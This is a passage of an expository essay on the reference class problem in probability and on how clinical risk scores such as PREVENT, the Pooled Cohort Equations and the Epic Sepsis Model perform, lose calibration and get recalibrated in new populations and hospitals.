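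Reichenbach's rule doesn't specify how reliable the statistics have to be. Henry Kyburg, an American philosopher, tried to make the choice of class mechanical. The procedure in his older paper *Objective Probability* (2013) starts by listing every class the person is known to belong to, with its frequency. When the frequencies of two classes conflict, the procedure drops the wider class if one lies inside the other, and drops both if neither does. The remaining frequency is the probability.

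Since people seldom know frequencies exactly, Kyburg then replaced them with intervals, and counted two intervals as disagreeing only if neither contains the other. If a narrow class's interval contains the wider class's more precise one, Kyburg uses the more precise one. Bacchus and colleagues call this the strength rule. In their example, between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, and all anyone knows about magpies is that between 0% and 99% of them do. Reichenbach's rule would give a magpie the useless range of 0% to 99%, while Kyburg's gives 70% to 80%.

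For Smith, Kyburg's method gives 45% to 55%. The first row disagrees with the second and covers a wider class, so the method discards it. The intervals in the third and fourth rows contain the second row's interval, so they do not disagree with it. This is sensible, but it assumes that Smith's town is much the same because there is no evidence that it is different. Thorn (2017), in *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, reaches a similar result while keeping the narrow class, arguing that one can often use the wider class's precise frequency to estimate the narrower one's.

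### Classes that overlap

Neither rule helps when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of Fred, who has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. In the example, 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers get heart disease, but nobody has figures for people who are both. These two rates put no limit on the rate for people like Fred. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, with 150 cases among those with high cholesterol and 90 among the smokers. If 50 people belong to both groups, all 50 could get heart disease, or none of them. Kyburg's method therefore gives Fred a probability somewhere between 0% and 100%. Reichenbach advised collecting data on people who belong to both classes in such cases.

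Bacchus and colleagues think it is wrong to give up here, because Fred's doctor still has to decide what to do. They propose considering every possible world that fits what the doctor knows, treating each as equally likely, and calculating the share in which Fred gets heart disease. This method always uses all the available information, but the assumption that the worlds are equally likely does not come from data on Fred or people like him.

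Using all the information can make a large difference, as a well-known puzzle about gatecrashers shows. In the version that Roth and Tolbert quote, 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 10 of them have paid. The crowd includes ten former Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and three Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Scout. The chance that he did not pay is 99% based on everyone at the rodeo, 10% based on the Scouts, and 33% based on the Canadians. Taken literally, the numbers prove that Alfred paid, although the puzzle is supposed to have no clear answer. No single reference class is enough for the proof, which has to combine them. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one of the ten must be both a Scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred is both.

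Some narrow classes are plainly illegitimate. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of a class made up of all jaundiced patients without hepatitis, plus Eric. It is narrower than the class of all jaundiced patients, and almost nobody in it has hepatitis. Kyburg and another philosopher, John Pollock, ruled out such classes by restricting the use of "or" in their definitions. Bacchus and colleagues object that some useful statistics need an "or", such as a single rate for Tay-Sachs disease, an inherited disorder, in the two populations where it occurs. Eric's class is illegitimate because its definition mentions hepatitis, which is what the doctor wants to predict.

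### Why a better theory of probability does not help

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every major account of what probability is faces the reference class problem, so adopting one of them does not settle which class is right. Frequentists define probability as frequency in a class, so they have to name the class. On the classical account, one counts equally possible cases, and the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. On the logical account, probability is the degree to which evidence supports a statement, so one must decide which evidence to include. On the propensity account, it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, so one must decide which features of John Smith's situation belong to the set-up.

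Some people treat probability as a person's degree of belief. If they require only that beliefs be consistent, they don't have to choose a group, but one may then believe anything about Smith's prospects, so the account offers no guidance. Hájek calls accounts that avoid the problem this way "no-theory theories". Those who also require beliefs to match known frequencies must decide which frequencies to use.

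Hájek divides the problem into two. The metaphysical problem is whether there is any fact about what Smith's probability is when he belongs to so many classes. The epistemological problem is which probability someone should rely on when thinking about Smith. Hájek's answer to the first is that probabilities are always conditional. Smith may have no unconditional chance of reaching 61, but he can have a chance of reaching 61 given that he is an Englishman of fifty with tuberculosis. This does not solve the second problem, because Smith's doctor must still choose which facts about him to condition on.

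Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, accepts the distinction but thinks physics can solve the metaphysical problem. On this view, a probability is the long-run frequency that the laws of physics produce from almost all starting conditions, so the laws determine it whatever class we have in mind. That may work for a coin, but Hubert admits that extracting precise predictions from physics is usually impossible for complex systems, and a man with tuberculosis is a complex system. Hubert also agrees with the mathematician Richard von Mises that some single events, such as winning a particular battle, have no probability in the scientific sense.

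### What a calibrated score means for one person

The reference class problem also applies to risk scores, even ones that researchers have checked on many groups. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, criticizes a common claim in the literature on fair algorithms. The claim is that if a score is calibrated within groups, such as races, so that predicted risks match observed frequencies in each group, then the score "means the same thing" for a person in any of them.

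In Hu's example, a model gives everyone a score of 8, meaning an 80% risk. The people are split equally among the eight combinations of race (Black or white), age (20 or 35) and sex. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman. The table shows how often the outcome occurs in some of the groups that include her.

| Group that includes Emily | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|
| White | 80% |
| Aged 20 | 80% |
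| White and aged 20 | 80% |
| Female | 67.5% |
| White and female | 65% |
| White, female and aged 20 | 70% |

The score is perfectly calibrated within each race, each age group, and each combination of the two. It is not calibrated within each sex, since 92.5% of the men have the outcome. So Emily's score means 80% if we think of her as white or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if we think of her as a woman, and 70% if we use all three facts. Calibration within race does not show that race is the right group to use for her.

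Hu also argues that only a perfect predictor could be calibrated within every group, because a model that makes any errors is miscalibrated for the group of people it got wrong. Hu adds that if we knew the right reference class for each person, we could look up the frequency in that class and would not need calibration to interpret the score.

The point about perfect predictors is weaker than it looks, because nobody can identify the people a model got wrong until the outcomes are known. The class invented for Eric has the same fault. Emily's case is more serious because her sex is on record from the start. Even the 70% from the narrowest group in the table may not be the right probability for her, since the example has only three features and a real Emily has many more. Hu mentions a disability as one that might change her probability again. Calibration within race and age is still a useful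 check on a model, but it cannot show that nothing else about Emily matters.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, instead concludes that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". For Höltgen, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which consists of a simplified description of the situation and a rule or model that turns this description into a number. The actress Angelina Jolie reported that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. They had presumably described her as a woman with a particular genetic mutation and looked up the rate for such women. Other doctors could have described her differently and reached another number. On Höltgen's view, neither number would be her true risk, because there is no true risk for an individual.

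According to Höltgen, predictions are useful if they are calibrated on the sets of cases that matter to the person using them. As in Dawid's test, the predictions for a set should add up to the number of events in it. Someone with calibrated predictions can work out in advance how well a policy will do, without knowing how any one case will turn out. In Höltgen's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1 unit and getting wet without one is a loss of 3, so taking an umbrella is the better choice when the chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecast is 50% on 40 days and 10% on another 60, and is calibrated on each set, rain falls on 20 days in the first set and 6 in the second. Taking an umbrella only on the first 40 days leads to a loss of 20 from the dry days in that set and 18 from the wet days in the other, or 38 in total. Always taking one leads to a loss of 74, and never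 taking one leads to a loss of 78.

Calibration alone is not enough to choose a method, though, as Höltgen acknowledges. Predicting the average for everyone can be perfectly calibrated too. Suppose that each of the eight groups in Hu's example has 100 people, and that treating someone who would not have had the outcome does 3 units of harm, while failing to treat someone who would have had it does 1. Treatment is then worthwhile above a risk of 75%. If everyone is given a risk of 80%, all 800 people are treated, 160 of them needlessly, and the total harm is 480. If each group is given its own rate, only the five groups above 75% are treated, Emily, at 70%, is not, and the total harm is 340. Both methods are calibrated among people given the same prediction, but the second is better because it separates people whose risks differ. This is a good reason to prefer a narrower class when there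 are enough data, and it does not require Emily to have a true probability.

Höltgen's account therefore resolves the metaphysical problem fairly well, but only by giving up the idea that Smith or Emily has a single true risk. The epistemological problem returns when someone has to choose the sets on which predictions should be calibrated. A hospital that makes thousands of similar decisions can reasonably care about the total, but Emily makes one decision and cares about people like her, which doesn't settle who those people are. Höltgen partly concedes this, writing that calibration is too much to assume for a set of only a few grave decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer. Good calibration in the past still gives some reason to trust a single prediction, but Höltgen suggests more caution than with many small decisions.

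That reason also depends on where the new patient comes from. Suppose a method overstates risks by 20 points on average across a large population. Höltgen's mathematics implies that the average overstatement would be below 5 points in at most 0.4% of possible samples of 500 cases. So a method that does well on a random sample of that size very probably does well on the population. The calculation covers only cases from that population, and a patient from another hospital or country may not belong to it.

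More data would narrow the disagreement between methods. Chang and colleagues cite Dawid's result that two sets of forecasts must almost entirely agree in the long run if they use the same information and both stay calibrated on every subset that can be defined from that information. They take this as a route to solving the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert claim only that data can reduce disagreement between models across many people, while the problem remains for any one person. Their view is easier to defend, because real data are finite and Dawid's result still depends on which information the forecasters used.

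### How a class can be wrong when none is uniquely right

A reference class can be wrong for Emily even if no class is uniquely right for her. It is wrong if its figure ignores a known fact about her that changes the frequency, and we can show this without knowing the perfect figure.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon held that a proper reference class should be homogeneous, meaning that no further division would change the frequency. Roth and Tolbert point out that finite data can't confirm this, because there are too many ways to divide a class. Finding one division that changes the frequency is enough to refute it. Similarly, Roth and Tolbert count it against a model if its average prediction is clearly wrong for any reasonably large class.

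In Hu's example with 100 people in each group, a score of 8 implies 320 cases among the 400 women, but only 270 occur. If 80% were the right rate, chance would usually move the count by only about 8, so a gap of 50 is too large to attribute to luck. This shows that the score leaves out something relevant to women, but not that 67.5% is the right figure for Emily, and the rate among white women of 20 is slightly higher. With only 10 people in each group, the same rates would give 27 cases among 40 women instead of the predicted 32, and luck could plausibly explain the difference. An analyst should also avoid testing feature after feature, because about one in twenty irrelevant features will look relevant at the usual 5% level.

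To judge whether Fred's smoking should change the 15% estimate, his doctor needs to know whether, among people with high cholesterol, smokers get heart disease more often than non-smokers. The 9% rate for smokers does not show that 15% is too high for him, because it is not limited to people with high cholesterol. Without data on that group, the doctor can still use knowledge of causes. Smoking damages the arteries, so 15% is probably too low for Fred, though nobody can say by how much. Roth and Tolbert caution that such causal theories also need testing against data.

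A figure is also not wrong just because someone with more information could make a better prediction. In the 1960s the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the standard odds, and used it successfully in casinos. The standard odds were still the right ones for players without the device. Kyburg similarly argues that exact measurements of a coin toss might let us predict how the coin will land, but that without them it is still sensible to call heads 50% likely. A doctor who does not know about Emily's disability is in the same position as the coin tosser, unlike a doctor who knows about it and ignores it.

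Sometimes one known fact is enough to settle which group's frequency applies, without new statistics. Roth and Tolbert retell a story from the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member of the Cosmos Club in Washington. A white woman at the club handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were Black and few of the members were, so she had presumably judged him by the frequency of attendants among Black people there. She could have seen her mistake without knowing how often Black men in ordinary dress turned out to be attendants, because every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin did not.

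## Clinical risk scores tested on new populations

Mistakes in a heart-disease score can take years to find, because an external validation needs up to ten years of records on who had a heart attack or stroke. Three American scores, Framingham, the Pooled Cohort Equations and PREVENT, have a long record of such tests. In new places they mostly still rank patients fairly well, but the risks they predict are often too high or too low.

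### Framingham and the Pooled Cohort Equations

In the British test that Van Calster and colleagues describe, Framingham ranked patients about as well as QRISK2 but overestimated their risk. It also overestimated risk in some other European populations, which is partly why European researchers developed their own score, SCORE.

The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association introduced the Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE) in 2013. *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations* reports that the data came from 24,626 Americans, 20,338 White and 4,288 Black. The PCE use the formula for White people for anyone who is neither White nor Black.

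Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, tested the PCE on 193,885 members of a Californian health plan. The patients were 40 to 75 years old in 2013, had no diabetes or known ASCVD (disease caused by fatty deposits in the arteries, mainly heart attacks and strokes), and had not taken statins in the previous two years. Among those with a predicted risk of 10% or more, the average prediction was 16.8%, but only 8.0% had an event within ten years. For predictions between 7.5% and 10%, the figures were 8.7% and 4.5%. The PCE still ranked patients reasonably well, with a C-index (a version of the AUROC that accounts for when events happen) of 0.725.

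Other American tests had similar results. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* compared the PCE with PREVENT in 298,276 patients and found that the PCE substantially overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT risk score for cardiovascular risk* (Mathew, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reported a calibration slope of 0.51 for the PCE in US veterans, which means that high and low predictions were about twice as far apart as the outcomes justified.

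The PCE also overestimated risk in China. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models for Estimating ASCVD*, followed 79,497 adults from the Kailuan community. The men had 65 events for every 100 the PCE predicted, and the women had 85.

A score's country of origin is a poor guide to whether it will fit, at least in a country as large and varied as China. China-PAR, which researchers built from Chinese cohorts recruited between 1998 and 2001, did better in Kailuan for men, with 82 events per 100 predicted. For women it did much worse, with only 52. Yet Li and colleagues cite a study from Yinzhou, a developed area of south-eastern China, in which the same score underestimated risk by 20% in men and 40% in women, and they also cite a rural area in the north where the PCE underestimated risk by more than three quarters.

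### PREVENT

The American Heart Association released PREVENT in 2023. It is based on data from more than 3 million people, leaves out race and adds kidney function. American doctors' organizations have adopted it quickly, and *The coverage gap in PREVENT* (2026) reports that three major guidelines use it. One is the 2026 cholesterol guideline. *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline* describes how it replaces the Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE) with PREVENT and classes a ten-year risk of 10% or more as high.

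PREVENT performed well in early tests. In *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations*, Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested it on data representing 172.9 million Americans. It predicted fatal events better than the PCE did, in both ranking and calibration. Among patients in the Californian health plan with a predicted risk of 10% or more, the average prediction was 12.0%, and 11.6% had an event.

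Results from other health systems are less consistent. The American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk in Diverse* (2025) reports that PREVENT's average predictions were 5% or 6% at four hospital systems and were too low at Mass General Brigham, Mount Sinai and Vanderbilt. *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Practice* (Hong, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports modest underestimation and a C-index of 0.75 to 0.77 among 406,230 patients at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Among the 2.5 million veterans, calibration was good overall but the C-index was only 0.65, the clearest case of weak ranking among PREVENT's tests.

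An average can also hide opposite errors in different groups. Au and colleagues found that PREVENT overestimated risk in Asian adults but underestimated it in 424,277 White members of the same health plan. The table shows these results and the Chinese ones on a single scale, where 100 would be perfect. The Californian figures include heart failure, unlike the Kailuan figures.

| People | Score | C-index | Events per 100 predicted |
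|---|---|---|---|
| Men in Kailuan | PCE | 0.675 | 65 |
| Women in Kailuan | PCE | 0.735 | 85 |
| Men in Kailuan | PREVENT | 0.685 | 129 |
| Women in Kailuan | PREVENT | 0.737 | 103 |
| White Californians | PREVENT | 0.764 | 119 |
| Asian Californians | PREVENT | 0.773 | 85 |
| Chinese Californians | PREVENT | 0.806 | 78 |
| Korean Californians | PREVENT | 0.748 | 72 |

The C-index is a poor guide to which rows have accurate predictions. PREVENT had its highest C-index among Chinese Californians but still predicted too many events for them, while it predicted too few for men in Kailuan. The different outcomes do not explain this contrast, which is even larger for ASCVD alone, with 67 events observed per 100 predicted among Chinese Californians and 129 among the men in Kailuan. A correction for "Chinese patients" based on the California data would therefore have made predictions for the Kailuan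 men worse.

Adding more information about each patient did not reliably improve the predictions either. PREVENT has a fuller version with up to three extra inputs: a blood-sugar test, a urine test for kidney damage, and the deprivation of the patient's neighbourhood. With the fuller version, events per 100 predicted rose from 85 to about 104 among Asian adults, but also from 119 to about 159 among White adults, whose risk was already underestimated. Most patients in both groups had no result for either test, and Au and colleagues suggest that missing results may explain part of the difference.

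PREVENT underestimated cardiovascular risk in people with rheumatoid arthritis, a disease it leaves out. *Performance of the Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events Calculator in Rheumatoid Arthritis* covers 30,687 American patients with the disease, who had 183 cardiovascular events for every 100 predicted. For ASCVD alone, they had 225 events for every 100 predicted by PREVENT, but only 138 for every 100 predicted by the older PCE. The PCE probably came closer because they tend to overestimate risk in general, which partly makes up for leaving out the arthritis. Switching these patients to PREVENT, the newer and generally better score, would have made their ASCVD estimates less accurate.

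### Models that lost their ranking

The heart scores kept most of their ability to rank patients, but many models from the first months of COVID-19 did not. Maestre-Muñiz, Arias and Lucendo (2022), in *Predicting In-Hospital Mortality in Severe COVID-19*, found 71 published models for predicting which hospital patients would die. Of these models, 37 had an AUROC or C-index above 0.9 in their original data, and the highest value was a perfect 1.

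The researchers had the measurements needed to test 25 of the models on patients from their own hospital in Tomelloso, Spain, which admitted 444 adults with severe COVID-19 between February and May 2020. All 25 did worse than they had on their original data. The paper gives a range of 0.654 to 0.806, but its table also lists two lower values, 0.636 and 0.562, the last of which is hardly better than chance. Even the best result is uncertain because it comes from only 84 patients. The test measured how well the models ranked patients by risk, not their calibration, and results from one hospital don't show how the models would have done elsewhere.

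Adam Chekroud and colleagues found an even steeper fall in accuracy in their 2024 *Science* paper, *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*. Their models predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to antipsychotic drugs. The predictions were accurate within the trial that supplied the data but no better than chance in other trials. Building a model on several trials combined did not improve its predictions for a trial that had been left out.

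### Why a score fails in a new place

A different mix of patients can weaken ranking on its own, as in the example of the diabetes clinic. At Tomelloso, one model put 91% of the patients into its two highest risk groups, which left it few ways to tell them apart. The veterans were also rather alike. About 94% were men, and most were probably at fairly high risk to begin with, since 16% of the whole group had a cardiovascular event during a median follow-up of less than six years. This similarity may explain much of PREVENT's low C-index among the veterans.

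The baseline incidence may also differ, meaning that people with the same entries in the formula fall ill more often in one place than in another. Anything the formula omits, such as diet, pollution or poverty, can cause this. Comparing overall rates of disease can mislead when checking for this problem. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for narrowed heart arteries in patients with chest pain. Its predictions were too high in Innsbruck, Austria, even though 44% of patients there had the condition, compared with 31% in the data used to develop the model. Based on the recorded characteristics of the Innsbruck patients, the model predicted even more disease than there was.

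When treatment has changed, it is less clear which risk a score should predict. PREVENT's developers used recent data, from a time when many people started statins during follow-up, so its predictions are closer to the risk under modern care. But a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin wants to know the risk without one, so Lee and colleagues looked at treated and untreated patients separately. Among everyone with a PREVENT risk between 7.5% and 10%, the average prediction of 8.6% closely matched the 8.1% who had an event, but 13.5% of those who took no statin during follow-up had an event, compared with 6.1% of those who did.

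This gap almost certainly overstates what statins achieved. Lee and colleagues counted patients as treated if they collected a single prescription at any time before an event or the end of the study. Someone who had a heart attack in the first year had less than a year to collect one, while someone who stayed healthy had ten. Patients who start statins also differ from those who don't, and only 11% of the treated group had the drug for more than 80% of the follow-up. The true risk without statins was probably above 8.6%, but it is hard to say how far above from these data.

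Two places may also measure the same thing differently. Van Calster and colleagues mention laboratory kits that give different readings and ultrasound results that depend on who does the scan. Missing data can also make predictions less accurate. Au and colleagues had no smoking status for about 30% of patients and counted them all as non-smokers, which makes the prediction too low for any who did smoke. Hong and colleagues filled gaps in the Duke records with the median value for the patient's race and sex. PREVENT underestimated risk more in the larger group that included these patients than among the 127,151 patients with complete records. *The coverage gap in PREVENT* argues that filling gaps cannot solve the problem, because whether patients have had a blood test is related to their risk.

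Errors in counting the outcome can make a sound score look wrong. Li and colleagues counted only heart attacks and strokes caused by blocked arteries, and think they may have missed some. If so, every score they tested would seem to predict too many events. The Kaplan–Meier method can have the opposite effect, because it treats people who die of other causes as if they had only left the study. If 20 of 100 people die of cancer at the start of a study and 8 of the other 80 later have a heart attack, the share who had a heart attack is 8%, but Kaplan–Meier gives 8 out of 80, or 10%. Harris, Bilker and Hennessy (2026), in *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations*, point out that the Duke study used this method, so some of the underestimation there may not be real.

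Overfitting is a fault in the model itself. It happens when researchers fit a complicated model to too few patients, so the model picks up chance patterns along with real ones. The chance patterns don't hold in new patients, so the model ranks their risk less accurately and makes predictions that are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. Many of the COVID-19 models were vulnerable to overfitting, as 24 of them were based on hospital records of fewer than 300 patients.

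But overfitting does not fully explain the results at Tomelloso. One model had an AUROC of 0.921 in its original data and 0.975 when its developers tested it on patients from another institution. At Tomelloso, its AUROC was 0.670. Another model's AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.826 and then to 0.562. An overfitted model should do badly on any new patients, including those at a nearby hospital. These two did fairly well in their developers' tests but badly in Spain, so something about the setting must have mattered too. Most of the developers' tests used patients from the same city or country as the original data. Chekroud and colleagues' result with combined trials is also hard to explain by overfitting alone, since a model built on several trials should depend less on chance patterns in any one of them.

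### What recalibration can repair

When a score gives the wrong risks in a new population, researchers often recalibrate it, which means adjusting its predictions with local data while keeping the formula's inputs and their relative weights. The simplest kind of recalibration changes only the baseline. The table uses invented numbers for two towns, each with 2,000 people in four groups of 500. In both towns, the original score predicts 180 events but only 90 occur.

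| Group | Original prediction | Prediction halved | True risk, Town A | True risk, Town B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | 4% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| High cholesterol only | 8% | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| High blood pressure only | 8% | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| Both conditions | 16% | 8% | 8% | 7% |
| Events among 2,000 people | 180 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Halving every prediction gives the right total in both towns. In Town A it also gives the right risk for each group, because only the baseline was wrong. In Town B, cholesterol makes no difference to risk, and the score gives too little weight to blood pressure. People with high cholesterol alone and people with high blood pressure alone both had a predicted risk of 8%, so halving gives both groups 4%, when their true risks are 2% and 7%. A more elaborate recalibration would not help, because any rule that converts old predictions into new ones must give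 both groups the same figure.

A researcher who checked only the total would think recalibration had worked equally well in both towns. Town B is a realistic case. Li and colleagues note that high blood pressure is common in China and that strokes make up more of its cardiovascular disease than in Western countries, where heart disease dominates. They expect this to change how much each risk factor matters.

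The researchers worked out their recalibration on 60% of the Kailuan participants and tested it on the rest. Giving the PCE a new baseline and new averages for the risk factors nearly corrected the total for men, with 98 events occurring for every 100 predicted. But the calibration slope was still 0.655, when it should be 1, so predictions were too high for high-risk men and too low for low-risk men. Also shrinking all the formula's weights by one common factor raised the slope to 1.005 and reduced the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 1.5 percentage points to 0.3.

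So recalibration can correct a model that exaggerates every risk factor to the same degree, but not errors like those in Town B, where the model gives one factor too much weight and another too little. The C-index for the Kailuan men stayed at 0.677 after both corrections because neither changed the men's ranking by predicted risk.

To correct the score for Town B, researchers would have to re-estimate the weights from local data. Doing this in Innsbruck improved the model's calibration. But estimating new weights takes many more patients than estimating a new baseline, and with too few, the weights will be overfitted. Even extensive local work may help only a little. At Duke, Hong and colleagues retrained models on local records and also recalibrated PREVENT with machine learning, but calibration improved only modestly.

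Harris and colleagues propose one reason recalibration might not be enough for PREVENT. Someone who dies of cancer cannot have a heart attack later, so PREVENT includes an estimate of deaths from other causes. It treats all these deaths as one category, although cancer, overdose and suicide affect different people and vary in frequency between populations. Changing the baseline for heart disease does not correct this. Harris and colleagues think using a single category may help explain why PREVENT underestimates risk in Black veterans and in poorer patients, two groups in which they expect more deaths from overdose, suicide and injury.

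Harris and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and have not tested it. It may also get the direction of the error wrong. Extra overdose deaths alone would leave fewer people alive to have heart attacks, which should make PREVENT's predictions too high for these groups instead of too low. A simpler explanation, which they also allow for, is that these patients have risk factors for heart disease that PREVENT does not measure.

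### A group's error and one patient's

The arthritis study gives doctors good reason to think that PREVENT will underestimate the risk for their next patient with the disease, but it does not show which patients in the study had inaccurate estimates. For every 100 events predicted, 183 occurred, and nobody can tell which patients had the extra 83. Even identifying those patients would not show whose estimates were wrong, because a patient with an inaccurate estimate may stay well and one with an accurate estimate may have a heart attack.

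Such results also come late. PREVENT dates from 2023, so no patient scored with it in a clinic has yet been followed for ten years. Researchers avoid the wait by calculating the score from old records. The Californian patients in Lee and colleagues' study entered in 2013, and the patients in Au and colleagues' study entered in 2009. Their outcomes show how PREVENT would have performed under the treatments of those years. A doctor who uses it today has to assume that the relation between the risk factors and heart disease has not changed much since.

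Researchers can find an error only in groups that the records identify. The figure for Korean Californians exists because the health plan asked its members about their ethnicity, though about a quarter of the Asian members had not specified theirs. If a patient's record lists only "Asian", a doctor cannot tell from these results whether the score needs a large correction, as it does for Korean adults, or almost none, as for Southeast Asian adults other than Vietnamese.

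## One sepsis alert compared across hospitals

Researchers can test a sepsis alert much faster than a heart-disease score, because patients who develop sepsis in hospital usually do so within hours or days. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment improves survival. Epic Systems includes a sepsis alert, the Epic Sepsis Model, in its electronic medical records software. The model gives each hospital patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses.

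Epic released version 1 of the alert in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on nearly 40,000 hospitalizations. They found an AUROC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The alert went off for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It caught only 33% of sepsis cases, according to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

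The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases by billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards is little help.

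Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this problem in 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations. Version 1 of Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.87 when they used scores from the whole stay, but 0.62 when they used only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, the AUROC fell to 0.47, no better than chance. Part of this last drop occurred because less information is available early in a stay. A basic comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders also got worse, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model fell further, probably because it relied partly on what clinicians had already noticed.

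### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of giving each input a fixed weight, and hospitals can refit it to their own past patients before use. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 health care organizations still had version 1.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency department visits. The University of Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University each contributed one large academic hospital that takes complex cases. Emory contributed six academic and community hospitals in Georgia, and MetroHealth contributed a Cleveland hospital that serves many poor and uninsured patients. All four systems had tuned the model beforehand. The researchers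 defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require signs of organ failure along with a culture and antibiotics. To compare the sites, they found the threshold at each that would have caught 60% of cases before onset.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
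| Patients without sepsis who reach it | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but a flagged patient there was less likely to have sepsis than one in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

Version 1 ran silently at all four sites, so Wong and colleagues could compare the two versions on the same patients. Version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a positive predictive value between 7% and 14%. Version 2 did better at every site, but performance varied about as much between hospitals as between versions. Version 1's AUROC at its best site was slightly higher than version 2's at Michigan. The difference between version 2's AUROC of 0.92 in Cleveland and version 1's 0.63 in the 2021 study therefore can't be credited entirely to the new model, because the patients and the definition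 of sepsis also changed.

The new version depends much less on clinicians' suspicions. Its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when calculated using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. Its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the site.

Staff at the four sites could see the alerts, which may have biased the results. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and these orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alert could cause its own prediction to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed the same after version 2 arrived, but this is only partly reassuring because version 1 had already been sending alerts. Better evidence comes from two other health systems in the Boston area, where staff could not see the scores. The AUROCs there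 were 0.86 and 0.89, so any such bias is probably small.

### The same score in two hospitals

If one patient at Michigan and another at Emory both reached a score of 25, the thresholds in the table would trigger an alert for the Michigan patient but not for the Emory patient. Neither hospital has necessarily made a mistake. Dutta and colleagues warn that the score is not a percentage risk, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Tuning also gives each hospital its own version of the formula, so patients with identical blood tests and vital signs may get different scores at different hospitals.

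It would be natural to infer that the Michigan patient is in more danger, but the thresholds do not show this. By Bayes' rule, the odds of sepsis for a patient who scores 25 are

odds(sepsis | score 25) = odds(sepsis) × P(score 25 | sepsis) / P(score 25 | no sepsis)

The thresholds show only that 60% of patients with sepsis reach a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, not how many patients with or without sepsis score about 25. To interpret a score of 25, each hospital has to count how many of its own patients with similar scores developed sepsis.

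A single threshold would therefore work unevenly across hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic recommends 25 as a starting point for evaluating version 2. At that threshold, the alert would catch fewer than 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan. It would catch more than 60% at the other three systems, but with more false alarms.

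The best threshold can also vary within one health system. At Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area, Dutta and colleagues found that the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms was 9 for all encounters but 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. A patient admitted that way with a score of 12 is above the first threshold but below the second. This is the reference class problem again, but the narrower group has over 43,000 encounters, so there is little reason to prefer the wider one.

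### Counting patients or counting predictions

A patient who stays for several days gets hundreds of scores, so researchers have to decide how to count them. Tuttle and colleagues tried two methods on the same 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals near Boston, using version 2 of the alert without local tuning.

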